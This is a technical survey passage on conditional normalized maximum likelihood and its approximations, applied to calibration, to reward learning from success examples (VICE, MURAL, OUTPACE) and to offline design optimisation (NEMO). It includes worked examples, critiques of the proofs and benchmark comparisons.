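Here $\hat p_y$ is the trained network's probability for label y, $g_y$ is the gradient of its log loss on that label, and G is the Fisher information averaged over the n training inputs. The weight α sets how much the query point counts relative to a training example. The user stores the network and a compressed form of G, then computes one gradient per label for each query. The method is less accurate where the network's response to a new example is far from linear.

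For linear regression with α = 1, the normalising constant is 1 + h, so the formula reproduces the exact result Γ = log(1 + h). If a network is flexible enough to change its output on any one training image without affecting the others, the formula gives every label a refitted probability of exactly 1 at every training image, and the prediction is uniform. Exact conditional NML has the same problem.

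Ng and colleagues call this the "infinity problem" and restrict the refit by penalising changes to the weights and to the network's outputs on the training images. When the network is nearly certain about those images, the penalty is too strict for unlikely labels to fit, so they also soften the network's probabilities with a temperature setting. They also add a small number to G so that it has an inverse.

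The choice of α directly affects the prediction. Suppose the trained network gives label A a probability of 0.9 and label B a probability of 0.1, and the refitted values with α = 1 are 0.909 and 0.181. The predicted probability of A is then 0.909/(0.909 + 0.181) = 0.83. With α = 5, the increases are five times as large, so the refitted values are 0.945 and 0.505 and the prediction is 0.65. With α = 10, the prediction is 0.52.

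To check the formula, Ng and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and refit it 600 times, once for each of the ten labels on 20 images from each of three collections. The correlation between the formula's estimates of complexity and the values from refitting was 0.93 for CIFAR-10 images and about as high for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. It was considerably lower for handwritten digits, which are the least like the training data. The refits used the same restrictions as the formula, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of those restrictions.

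On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, IF-COMP was better calibrated than ACNML and an ensemble of 30 networks at the three highest of five severity levels. At the second-lowest level only the ensemble did better, and at the lowest all the methods were similar. On the more severe corruptions, IF-COMP also beat the ordinary network with the same temperature setting, which is IF-COMP with α = 0, so its advantage cannot come only from lowering confidence everywhere. The ACNML results do not rule out that explanation for ACNML. IF-COMP was also faster, taking 0.016 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 0.23 seconds for ACNML on the same type of network.

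Ng and colleagues also used the complexity estimate to detect unfamiliar images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen image from a very different collection scored higher than a CIFAR-10 image 95.6 per cent of the time, better than all 20 competing methods. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the figure was 79.4 per cent, which ranked in the middle of the methods compared. The estimate can therefore flag unfamiliar images even where it tracks actual refits less well.

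### Language models

Published applications of conditional NML to language models are hard to find. A multiple-choice question with four options would need only four refits, but an open-ended question has far too many possible answers to refit the model on each.

Two recent methods for calibrating language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) places a probability distribution over these matrices and tests this on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) updates the matrices when a question arrives, which resembles conditional NML. However, the update only moves the model's stated confidence, in small steps, towards a second estimate from the original model. It does not measure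 how well the model could fit each rival answer, so it has no equivalent of Γ.

### What remains of the guarantee

Shtarkov's argument works for any procedure that gives each label a positive score. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the prediction with the smallest worst-case regret relative to those scores. Each approximation is therefore still minimax optimal against a reference learner that knows the true label and uses the same limited refit. But this reference is no longer the best-fitting member of the model class, so the guarantee is weaker evidence that the prediction is good.

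An incomplete refit may lower the probability of the label being fitted, so Γ can be negative, which is impossible in the exact version. Zhou and Levine saw this probability rise and fall during fine-tuning. Mourtada and Gaïffas's bound on the average loss also no longer applies, because it requires the reference to minimise the total loss over the training data and the query point.

The limits on the refit largely determine the size of Γ. The number of steps, the width of the Gaussian, λ and α all move the prediction closer to the ordinary network's or closer to a uniform one. Zhou and Levine tuned α on ordinary held-out data, but tuning any of these settings that way does not show whether they suit unfamiliar inputs.

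Comparisons between query points can be more reliable than the values themselves. In IF-COMP, for example, a larger α raises every Γ without changing their order, although changing the temperature can reorder them. A user therefore needs to choose α to get a probability, but not to find the most uncertain inputs.

The theory behind the exact method is also still changing. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, report that the NML-type predictors from their earlier work might fail on some simple model classes that can be learned when the data come from a random source. They return to the criterion that leaves out each of the N examples in turn and averages the regret. For coins, they show that the smallest worst-case average regret is about 1/N in natural logarithms, twice what is possible when the tosses come from a coin in the class.

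For more general classes with two labels, they prove an upper limit of roughly (d log N)/N, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The limit is useful when d is much smaller than N. A network that can fit random labels on its entire training set presumably has a d of at least N, in which case the limit is larger than the regret from always predicting one half.

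## Learning a reward from examples of success

Recognising a finished task is often easier than writing a reward function for it. Someone who wants a robot to open a door can supply some states in which the door is open. A *success classifier* learns to tell those states from others, and its output serves as the reward. Ordinary success classifiers often give an agent no direction until it has found the goal by itself, so Li and colleagues developed meta-NML, the one-step approximation to conditional NML.

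### Training the classifier against the agent

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method for learning from such examples. The examples show the desired outcome, so the user doesn't need to know how to achieve it.

The classifier also needs examples of failure. One option is to collect states from an agent that acts at random, train the classifier once and leave it fixed. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for robot learning, explains that an agent maximising its reward may discover states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, and that a fixed classifier never corrects the mistake.

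VICE therefore retrains the classifier as the agent learns. In each round, the agent acts according to its current *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions. The classifier then learns to separate the success examples from the states the agent has visited, and the agent trains its policy on the updated reward. If the classifier wrongly gives a state a high probability of success, the agent learns to go there, and the state becomes an example of failure. The reward is the log-odds of success, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. With natural logarithms, the reward is 2.2 when D is 0.9, 0 when D is 0.5, and −4.6 when D is 0.01.

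Fu and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with VICE on three simulated tasks. An agent had to navigate a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a target, and a robot arm had to push an object into place. The observations in the maze and pushing tasks included images. The user supplied 1,000 success states for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials for the version in which the agent tries to be in a success state at every step. The last column is for an agent that receives a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

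| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant starts 3 metres from its target, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. VICE did better than the true success signal on two of the tasks. This is possible because the true signal is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, while the classifier's output can rise before then.

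### Flat rewards and false peaks

The classifier's output does not always rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a zigzag maze in which the agent starts at the top left and the success examples lie at the bottom right. Early in training, the agent has visited only states far from the examples, and all of them count as failures. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly with a sharp boundary anywhere between them. It then gives every visited state a success probability close to zero, so moving towards the goal earns no more reward than moving away from it.

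Using log-probabilities as the reward does not solve this. Suppose the classifier gives two visited states probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. The logarithms differ a lot, but swapping the two values would barely change the classifier's training loss, so their order carries little information about which state is closer to the goal.

Earlier methods smoothed the classifier with standard forms of regularisation, such as penalising large weights, stopping training early or training on blends of examples. A smoother classifier gives higher rewards to states that resemble the goal, which can be misleading in a maze. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an account of the work for a general audience, explains that the regularised classifier gives a high reward to positions just across the last wall from the goal, because their coordinates are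 close to it. The agent settles there and never explores the rest of the corridor.

### Conditional NML as the reward

Li and colleagues' method, MURAL, keeps VICE's cycle but replaces the classifier's prediction with conditional NML.

1. The user supplies a set of success examples.
2. The agent acts, and every state it visits joins a pool of failures.
3. The method draws equal numbers of states from the examples and the pool.
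4. For each state that needs a reward, meta-NML uses this sample to estimate the conditional NML probability of success, and that probability is the reward.
5. The agent updates its policy using these rewards, and the cycle returns to step 2.

A simple case shows what this reward does. Suppose the environment has a finite number of states and the classifier has a separate parameter for each one, so that data about one state don't affect the others. Let G be the number of success examples at a state and N the number of times the agent has visited it. Each state is then like a coin with G heads and N tails, so exact conditional NML follows Laplace's rule, and the reward is

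$$r=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

Where there are no success examples, this is 1/(N + 2).

This connects MURAL to *count-based exploration*, which gives an agent a bonus for visiting a state and shrinks the bonus with each visit. Count-based methods usually add this bonus to a separate task reward, while MURAL uses one classifier to provide both.

The table applies the formula to four states. It also gives the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, G/(N + G), and the predictive regret Γ.

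| State | G | N | Ordinary estimate | Reward | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited, no examples | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Visited 8 times, no examples | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 bits |
| Goal, visited often | 5 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.014 bits |
| Even mix of labels | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.014 bits |

### The reward at the goal

The goal state in the third row has a lower reward than a state that the agent has visited eight times without success. Its reward equals that of an unsuccessful state after 15 visits, since 6/102 = 1/17. Before the agent first reaches the goal, the reward there is 6/7, or about 0.86. Each visit lowers it, because the method counts every visit as a failure even when the agent has done the task. The reward therefore keeps falling as the agent learns to return to the goal more often.

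The labelling rule, which MURAL takes from VICE, causes this problem because it counts the agent's visit to a state as evidence that the state is not a success. Conditional NML is not the cause, since the ordinary estimate at the same state is even lower, at 0.05.

Drawing equal numbers of examples and visited states largely repairs it. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 visits in total, 95 of them to the goal, and all five success examples are of that one state. If the method draws 1,000 times from the examples and 1,000 times from the visits, the goal appears 1,000 times as a success and about 95 times as a failure, so its reward is 1,001/1,097, or 0.91. Even if the agent spends all its time at the goal, the counts are 1,000 and 1,000, and the reward is one half. More generally, let a be the share of the examples at a state and b the share of the agent's visits there. With m draws from each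 group, the expected counts give

$$r=\frac{ma+1}{ma+mb+2}.$$

For large m, this is close to a/(a + b) at any state that has examples. The reward there is above one half as long as the agent visits the state less often than it occurs among the examples.

The balance has a side effect when there are many ways to succeed. If the examples are spread evenly over ten states and the agent always finishes in the same one, that state has a = 0.1 and b = 1, and its reward is only 0.09. The agent has an incentive to try the other nine, although the user may not care which of the ten it reaches.

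Balanced sampling also changes the bonus for new states. Li and colleagues use a sample of 2,048 states for the classifier, half of them drawn from a pool of up to 500,000 visited states. When the pool is full, a state the agent has visited eight times will be missing from about 98 per cent of samples. A classifier with separate parameters for each state then gives it a reward of one half, as if the agent had never been there. The bonus therefore depends on a state's share of recent visits, while an ordinary count-based bonus depends on the total number of visits. A classifier that generalises between neighbouring states reduces this effect, because visits to nearby states also lower the reward.

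Asking the user is a more direct way to address the false labels. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes an extension of classifier rewards in which the robot occasionally shows the user an image and asks whether the task is done. This method needs labels for only a tiny fraction of the images seen in training.

### Novelty and chance earn the same reward

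MURAL uses the predicted probability as the reward and does not use Γ. The agent therefore gets the same reward in a state it has never visited as in a state with an even mix of labels, although Γ differs between the two. This matters most late in training. With one goal state and balanced samples, an agent that has mastered the task earns about one half at the goal, the same as in a state it has never visited. The reward in a new state falls slowly, because it depends on that state's share of the agent's visits. With a full pool and a classifier that has separate parameters, it takes roughly 1,000 visits to halve that reward.

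The method raises the reward of some uncertain states and lowers that of others, because Laplace's rule pulls every estimate towards one half. It raises the reward of a rarely visited state without examples, where the ordinary estimate is zero. With five examples, it lowers the reward of a goal that the agent has not reached yet from 1 to 0.86. MURAL encourages exploration because most states an agent meets are not successes, so it raises their reward.

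Li and colleagues justify conditional NML partly by its worst-case regret. They want the classifier to stay uncertain about whether a little-visited state lies on the way to the goal. But the theorem measures regret in predicting the label, which records whether the state itself is a success. A corridor in the middle of a maze is not a success, so a perfect predictor of labels would give it a reward of zero. The guarantee therefore does not show that the reward leads to good exploration. Support for that claim comes from the link to visit counts and from experiments.

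The tabular formula also gives the agent no direction, since every unvisited state without success examples has the same reward. Li and colleagues argue that a neural network provides this direction by generalising between similar states. Even with a model that generalises, exact refits would not always provide it. Suppose the agent has visited positions 0 to 4 in a corridor, the success examples start at position 10, and the classifier is a logistic regression. The classifier can place its boundary on either side of a query point between 4 and 10. Whether the point is labelled a success or a failure, the refit can therefore give that label a probability close to 1. The reward is then about one half throughout the gap.

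A slope appears in the reward when the refit is limited, as it is in meta-NML, so the reward's useful shape comes partly from the approximation. One gradient step fits the label "success" more easily near the examples and "failure" more easily near the visited states. In a task where a robot has to lift a ball, Li and colleagues found that the reward rose smoothly towards the ball's average position in the success examples, while an ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary.

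### Seven simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on two mazes, three tasks with a robot arm (pushing a puck, lifting a ball and opening a door), a maze for a four-legged ant, and a task in which a robotic hand moves an object on a table. Each task came with 150 success examples, and they ran each method with five random seeds. They compared MURAL with several kinds of alternative:

- VICE, which uses an ordinary classifier;
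- VICE with an added novelty bonus, based on exact visit counts in the mazes and on *random network distillation* in the robot tasks (a method that gives a bonus for states where one network predicts another's output badly);
- exploration methods based on curiosity or on how densely the agent has covered the states;
- a learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal;
- a reward for success alone, and a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

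MURAL outperformed the earlier methods on all seven tasks and did about as well as the distance reward or better. VICE's success rate showed that it often got stuck, even when its distance to the goal suggested progress. Li and colleagues tuned VICE's regularisation separately for each task, as they did MURAL's settings, so the comparison was fair to VICE.

Two further experiments removed parts of the method. Without meta-training, performance was much worse. In the other experiment, the conditional NML classifier was trained on visited states alone, which reduces the tabular formula to 1/(N + 2), and its output was added to the reward from an ordinary classifier. This also did poorly. Adding a novelty bonus to an ordinary classifier's reward therefore does not replace training a single classifier on both the successes and the failures.

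The pattern of exploration supports this interpretation. By the end of training, a MURAL agent had visited about 70 per cent of the state space, much more than VICE, but it still neglected areas that did not bring it closer to the examples.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the benefit of generalisation. They divided the zigzag maze into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that cells with similar coordinates were no longer near each other. MURAL still solved the task in most runs, and VICE did not. This experiment is the closest to the tabular theorem, and it suggests that the count-like bonus is useful by itself. MURAL did better in the original maze, where cells with similar coordinates were near each other.

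In a last test, the user's examples were incomplete. The agent started in the middle of a two-sided maze, and the five success examples were all at the far left. The right side contained five rewarding regions that were closer to the start but missing from the examples. MURAL first headed left, kept exploring in both directions, found the regions on the right and then concentrated on them. VICE went left and got stuck. Li and colleagues present MURAL's continued exploration as an advantage, and it is one if the user's examples are known to be incomplete. If the examples cover everything the user wants, the same exploration wastes time and, on a physical robot, may also cause damage.

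The results all come from simulated tasks. Li and colleagues report most of them as learning curves, without a table of final success rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. The classifier receives two numbers in the mazes, between four and seven in the arm tasks, fifteen for the ant, and only the object's position for the robotic hand. VICE had already learned from images, but MURAL might not transfer to them easily, because it weights training examples by their distance from the query point, and pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two situations are. The experiments also measure task completion, which does not show whether the predicted probabilities of success are accurate.

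*Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Classifiers*, a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning, is an earlier version of the same work, so it is not separate evidence.

### Choosing practice goals

The most direct successor, *Outcome-Directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023), uses conditional NML to help choose goals for an agent to practise on. Its method, OUTPACE, trains an agent that can aim for any goal it is given, using a sequence of intermediate goals picked from states the agent has already visited. The reward comes from a separate network that estimates how many time steps apart two states are.

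As in MURAL, desired outcomes count as successes and visited states as failures, and meta-NML gives each candidate a success probability p. OUTPACE scores the candidate's uncertainty as 1 − |1 − 2p|, which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. This score alone would lead the agent to explore without ever settling on the desired outcome, so Cho and colleagues add a second term, c(p − ½), for candidates with p above one half. With their default of c = 4, the sum simplifies to

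$$1-|1-2p|+4\max\left(p-\tfrac12,\,0\right)=2p.$$

For p = 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2 and the second term is zero. For p = 0.9, the uncertainty is also 0.2, but the second term adds 1.6. OUTPACE therefore gives the highest score to the candidate with the highest predicted probability of success. Its default version uses the same quantity as MURAL, even though the paper's title refers to uncertainty.

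Cho and colleagues found that this quantity was not reliable enough by itself, because numerical errors in the meta-NML estimate sometimes made places near the start, or at the edge of the explored area, look uncertain. They therefore also favour candidates that are many time steps from the start. When they removed this preference, the practice goals no longer advanced in a sensible order. When they removed conditional NML instead, the goals tended to get stuck at whatever point the distance network wrongly predicted to be farthest away.

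Cho and colleagues tested the full method on three mazes, an ant task and two robot-arm tasks, with five seeds each. Of the eight methods compared, only theirs set practice goals that moved consistently from the start to the desired outcome. The comparison did not include MURAL, so it does not show whether conditional NML works better for choosing goals than as a reward. They say the method's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because meta-NML takes gradient steps for every candidate.

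### Doing without NML

Later that year, *Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023), by the same three researchers, replaced conditional NML with a method that needs less computation. The method trains one network with several outputs, usually two. Every output has to label the success examples and the visited states correctly, but training pushes the outputs to differ on points drawn at random from the whole state space. At an unfamiliar state, one output may give a success probability of 1 and the other 0, so their average is one half. The average, which serves as the reward, is close to 0 at visited states and close to 1 at the goals, so it behaves much like the conditional NML prediction.

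The main reason for the change is speed. The new method evaluates each state with a single pass through the network, while OUTPACE had to compute gradients for thousands of states. Cho and colleagues also cite two problems with OUTPACE's distance estimate. It was unstable until the agent had become competent, and once the agent had gone far in one direction, all the practice goals tended to cluster in that direction. But they had added the distance estimate to compensate for errors in meta-NML, so the approximation indirectly caused these problems.

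The new method did better than OUTPACE on six tasks, all of which had desired outcomes in several separate places. This suited the new method because its classifier takes the particular goal as an input, while OUTPACE uses one classifier for all the goals together. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of dropping NML. The new method requires the user to know the limits of the state space, and Cho and colleagues expect it to be hard to scale to images.

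More recent work on practice goals uses diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. *Diffusion-based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Sayar, Iacca and colleagues, 2024) uses one to generate goals directly. Its method matched or outperformed nine others on three mazes and two simulated robot tasks. Paderborn University's *Accepted IEEE WCCI 2026 Paper!* announces a variant that uses a diffusion model already trained on images to turn heat maps of the agent's movements into candidate goals.

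*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) removes the learned reward and uses the success examples to learn directly how likely each action is to lead to future success. This helps indicate whether a state is on the way to the goal, which a label for the current state does not show.

*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) addresses exploration by having the user supply examples of simple skills, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, as well as examples of the finished task. During training, the agent switches between practising these skills and attempting the main task, which brings it into a wider range of situations. In the main experiments, the reward is 1 for the success examples and 0 for everything else, so there is no classifier to mislead the agent. However,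 the varied experience caused the agent to overestimate the future reward from some states. Ablett and colleagues correct this by penalising any estimate higher than the average for the success examples.

Ablett and colleagues tested the method on 19 simulated tasks and two with a physical robot arm. With 50 examples for each task and skill, the arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. With the same reward but without the extra skills and the penalty, it learned neither task. They also tried adding a novelty bonus from random network distillation to the basic reward, but this didn't improve the results. They suspect that the agent pursued novelty at the expense of the task. They didn't test conditional NML, whose bonus differs because it also depends on the success examples. Still, their results show that a few examples of intermediate skills can provide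 much of the guidance that MURAL gets from uncertainty.

Researchers still use ordinary success classifiers on physical robots. *SERL* offers two classifiers, one trained on hand-picked successes and failures and one trained by VICE. *PAKT* (2026) trains robots on four assembly tasks, such as inserting a memory module, with a separate classifier for each. The classifier takes images from the robot's wrist cameras as input, and the reward is 1 if the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* also uses kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand, so the reward does not have to encourage exploration as much.

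If such a system used conditional NML to compute the probability, the threshold would reverse the effect of conditional NML. An unseen state has a probability of one half, so it would earn no reward. In the tabular case, a state the agent had never visited would need at least five success examples to earn a reward, because four give a probability of 5/6 (0.83) and five give 6/7 (0.86).

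## Using the same predictions to avoid exploiting a learned score

MURAL rewards an agent for going where success is uncertain, and the agent learns from each visit. Someone choosing a new protein from old laboratory records may not be able to test candidates and learn from the results. *Offline model-based optimisation* is the search for the input with the highest true score, using only a fixed set of inputs and their measured scores. The inputs are often designs, and measuring a new one can mean physically building a molecule, an aircraft or a robot (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022, *Design-Bench*). In this setting, researchers have used conditional NML to keep the search away from inputs about which the data provide little information.

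### How a search finds a model's errors

The obvious approach is to fit a model to the measured scores and then adjust a design step by step to raise its predicted score, but this search also moves toward designs whose scores the model overestimates.

Suppose the true score of a design x is $10x-x^2$, and the data set contains the designs 0, 1, 2 and 3, with scores 0, 9, 16 and 21. The best-fitting straight line, 1 + 7x, misses each score by only 1 point. If designs up to x = 12 are allowed, a search for the highest predicted score ends at x = 12, where the line predicts 85 but the true score is −24. The best design is x = 5, with a true score of 25.

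The survey *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "objective hacking". Neural networks make it worse, because a design may have thousands of adjustable numbers and training does little to constrain predictions away from the data.

### NEMO step by step

*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) proposes NEMO, which replaces the single predicted score with a conditional NML distribution over possible scores. A score can be any number, so computing the exact distribution would require refitting the model infinitely many times. NEMO divides the range of scores into K equal bins, usually 20 or 40, and rounds each score down to the nearest bin.

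Even with 20 bins, exact conditional NML would need 20 full retrainings every time the design changed. NEMO instead keeps one network per bin and updates the networks while it improves the design:

1. Train all K networks on the data, and start from a good design in the data set.
2. For each bin, add the current design to the training data with that bin as its score, and take a gradient step on that bin's network. The added example usually has about the same weight as one training example.
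3. Record the probability that each network gives to its own bin, and divide by the sum to estimate the conditional NML distribution.
4. Move the design slightly in the direction that raises the expected score under this distribution, then return to step 2.

The distribution stays narrow near the measured designs, where the data limit the refits, and spreads out elsewhere. Fu and Levine illustrated this with a few points from a sine curve and 32 bins. The NML distribution was wide where there were no data, while an ensemble of 32 networks trained on resampled data often made confident but wrong predictions.

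Rounding creates a practical problem, because a small change in the design may leave the predicted bin unchanged and give the search no direction. Each network therefore computes a single number μ(x), which changes smoothly, and gives the score a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu(x)-k/K)}}$$

of reaching bin k. Fu and Levine print a plus sign before k/K, but the probability has to fall as the threshold rises.

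On the design tasks, Fu and Levine moved each design in the direction that raises the plain average of μ over the K networks, instead of using the normalised probabilities from step 3. They prove that raising μ in one network also raises that network's expected score. The proof does not extend to K networks that disagree, because a plain average and an NML expectation weight the networks differently.

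Coin flips roughly illustrate the difference. Averaging the two refits' predictions gives the "add ½" rule, while conditional NML gives Laplace's rule, which is more cautious.

### A bound with a gap in its proof

Fu and Levine's main theorem concerns exact conditional NML. It compares the expected score under the NML distribution with the expected score under the reference model, which is refitted with the true score of the query point. If scores run from 0 to $g_{\max}$, the theorem states that the two differ by at most

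$$2g_{\max}\sqrt{\Gamma/2},$$

with Γ in natural logarithms. The proof first bounds the difference in expected scores by the difference between the two distributions, and then bounds that by Γ.

The second step assumes that refitting with a given score makes that score at least as probable as any other refit does. This always holds with two possible scores, but it can fail with three. Consider a class with two members, and possible scores of 0, 5 and 10:

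- Member A gives score 0 a probability of 0.999 and score 10 a probability of 0.001.
- Member B gives score 5 a probability of 0.05 and score 10 a probability of 0.95.

Suppose the training data are 1,000 times as probable under A as under B. Refitting with score 0 or score 10 then selects A, and refitting with score 5 selects B. The recorded probabilities add up to 1.05, so Γ is 0.049. The expected score under NML is 0.25, but if the true score is 5, the reference is B, whose expected score is 9.75. The theorem allows these expected scores to differ by at most 3.1, but they differ by 9.5. The bound therefore needs an extra condition on the model class.

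Even where the condition holds, the bound is weak far from the data. Once Γ exceeds 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the bound is larger than $g_{\max}$ and therefore excludes no possible values. With 20 bins, Γ can reach 4.3 bits. Fu and Levine add that the bound effectively controls the distance from the true function if that function belongs to the model class. This claim is too strong when data are scarce. For example, a fair coin belongs to the class of all coins, but after a single head the reference has θ = 1.

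### Six design tasks

Fu and Levine tested NEMO on six tasks from an early version of Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems. The tasks were to find a superconductor with a high critical temperature, a fluorescent protein, a molecule that is active in a laboratory test, the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot, and body shapes for two walking robots, Ant and D'Kitty. Each method proposed 128 designs. The table compares NEMO with gradient ascent on a single fitted network, using the scores of each method's best and median designs, averaged over 16 runs.

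| Task | Best in data set | Single network, best | NEMO, best | Single network, median | NEMO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 127.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Protein | 3.15 | 2.89 | 3.36 | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Molecule | 6.56 | 6.64 | 6.68 | 6.40 | 5.81 |
| Hopper controller | 1,362 | 1,051 | 2,130 | 185 | 390 |
| Ant | 109 | 400 | 394 | 318 | 327 |
| D'Kitty | 216 | 391 | 432 | 255 | 181 |

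NEMO's best design beat the best one in the data set on every task. The other methods tested were an ensemble, Bayesian optimisation and three methods that use generative models to propose designs. NEMO's best design scored highest on three tasks, but its lead was clear only on the superconductor task. On the hopper task, its lead of 2,130 to 1,877 over the ensemble was smaller than the standard deviation of either method's score.

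The medians are less encouraging for a method meant to be cautious. On four tasks, NEMO's median design scored below the best design in the data set, although the search started from the best designs available. Fu and Levine write that NEMO beat every other method on superconductors by both measures, but in their results Bayesian optimisation had a higher median, 72.4.

For the superconductor, protein and molecule tasks, nobody synthesised the designs, so the "true" scores also came from a trained model, and a search could exploit that model's errors too. Kim and colleagues list inaccurate scoring of this kind as a limitation of scientific design benchmarks. Tuning is also difficult without access to true scores, because settings cannot be chosen by their results. Fu and Levine chose learning rates by grid search but do not explain how they scored the settings.

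To test the effect of NML, Fu and Levine stopped updating the networks after their initial training. Most superconductor designs then improved little, and the same happened in the protein and molecule tasks. The result supports refitting the networks at the current design, but it does not test normalisation, since neither version used it.

### Later methods on the same benchmark

NEMO remained competitive for several years. *RoMA* (2021) introduced a method that smooths the fitted network around each design before improving the design. On the same six tasks, RoMA's best designs averaged 1.705, NEMO's 1.687 and plain gradient ascent's 1.237, where 1 is the score of the best design in the data set. RoMA's lead over NEMO was larger for median designs, at 1.103 against 0.960.

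*Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) compared 15 methods on five tasks. Its own method, GTG, generates sequences of improving designs and had a mean rank of 1.6. NEMO came second with 4.8, ahead of gradient ascent with 7.6. Two of the tasks involve finding a DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein. Researchers have measured every possible sequence, so these tasks don't need a learned model to score the designs. NEMO came first on one of them and ninth on the other.

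NEMO's large lead on superconductors in 2021, however, did not appear in the 2024 comparison, which used a later version of the task. There, gradient ascent scored 0.509 and NEMO 0.502. The earlier lead may therefore have depended on how the original task scored designs or how Fu and Levine set up the methods.

Research has since moved in other directions. Tan et al. (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, train a model to rank designs instead of predicting their exact scores, and report better results than twenty existing methods. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods; the new method UGTL had the best mean rank, 3.1, and a ranking method came second with 4.8. NEMO is now often missing from such comparisons. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) compares its method with work since 2024,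 and NEMO is not among the eleven "commonly used" methods in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026).

### Why the score range matters

Conditional NML does not always lower the expected score of an unfamiliar design. In linear regression, it changes only the spread of the prediction. For the straight line fitted to four designs, the mean at x = 12 is still 85, while the standard deviation is 23 times that of the noise. A search that maximises the expected score would therefore still choose x = 12.

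The bins change this because they limit the possible scores. If the networks can fit every bin equally well, the expected score is the middle of the range. As an illustration, not taken from Fu and Levine's experiments, suppose the possible scores are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the fitted model predicts 10 for an unseen design. A flexible model class can fit any of the eleven scores there equally well, so conditional NML gives each a probability of 1/11. The expected score falls from 10 to 5, and Γ is 3.46 bits.

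Whether this discourages the search depends on the measured designs. The search prefers a measured design with a score of 8 to the unseen one. But if all the measured scores are below 3, the unseen design looks best, and the search moves to a region with no data. Extending the score range to 100 would raise the unseen design's expected score to 50 without any new information about it.

Fu and Levine use the range from the lowest to the highest score. If this range comes from the measured data, an unseen design gets an expected score near the middle of the observed scores. This is lower than the scores of the designs from which NEMO starts, so the effect is cautious. But the expected score then can't exceed the best score in the data set, which NEMO aims to beat. The version that averages μ avoids this problem because μ has no such ceiling.

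The pull towards the middle of the range makes unseen states attractive in MURAL, where the familiar alternatives mostly score near the bottom, but acts as a penalty in NEMO, where the search starts near the top.

### Deciding what ignorance is worth

Kim and colleagues note that methods that can request new measurements often seek out uncertain designs, while offline methods tend to avoid them. Both approaches can be right given the same predicted distribution of scores. Suppose the best known design scores 6, and an unseen design is equally likely to have any whole-number score from 0 to 10. Someone who must commit to one design should keep the known one, because the other has an expected score of 5. Someone who can test the unseen design first, and return to the known one if it scores lower, can expect a final score of 6.9. Testing is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than 0.9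 points.

NML supplies Γ as a measure of ignorance, but the designer must decide whether ignorance should raise or lower the score. The designer can add λΓ to the expected score, with λ positive to reward uncertainty or negative to penalise it. Some methods for training language models also penalise uncertainty, but they measure it differently.

The size of λ matters as well as its sign. If the best known design scores 3 and the range is 0 to 10, a penalty of more than 0.58 points per bit ranks the unseen design below it. If the range is 0 to 100, Γ rises only to 6.7 bits while the expected score rises to 50, so the penalty has to exceed 7.1 points per bit.

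Fu and Levine suggest that a search could also aim for a chosen level of confidence. For example, it could rank each design by the score it has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching. When the range is 0 to 10, that score is 1 for the unseen design, so the known design, with a score of 3, ranks higher. When the range is 0 to 100, the unseen design's score is 10 and it again ranks higher, so cautious rules of this kind still depend on the range.

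*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) builds the penalty into training instead. It uses gradient ascent to find designs that the model might be overestimating, then trains the model to give them lower scores. This lowers predictions regardless of where the middle of the range lies. But in the 2024 comparison, the method had a mean rank of 8.2, behind both NEMO and plain gradient ascent. A penalty on uncertainty can also be too large, in which case the search never leaves the data set and returns the best design already measured.

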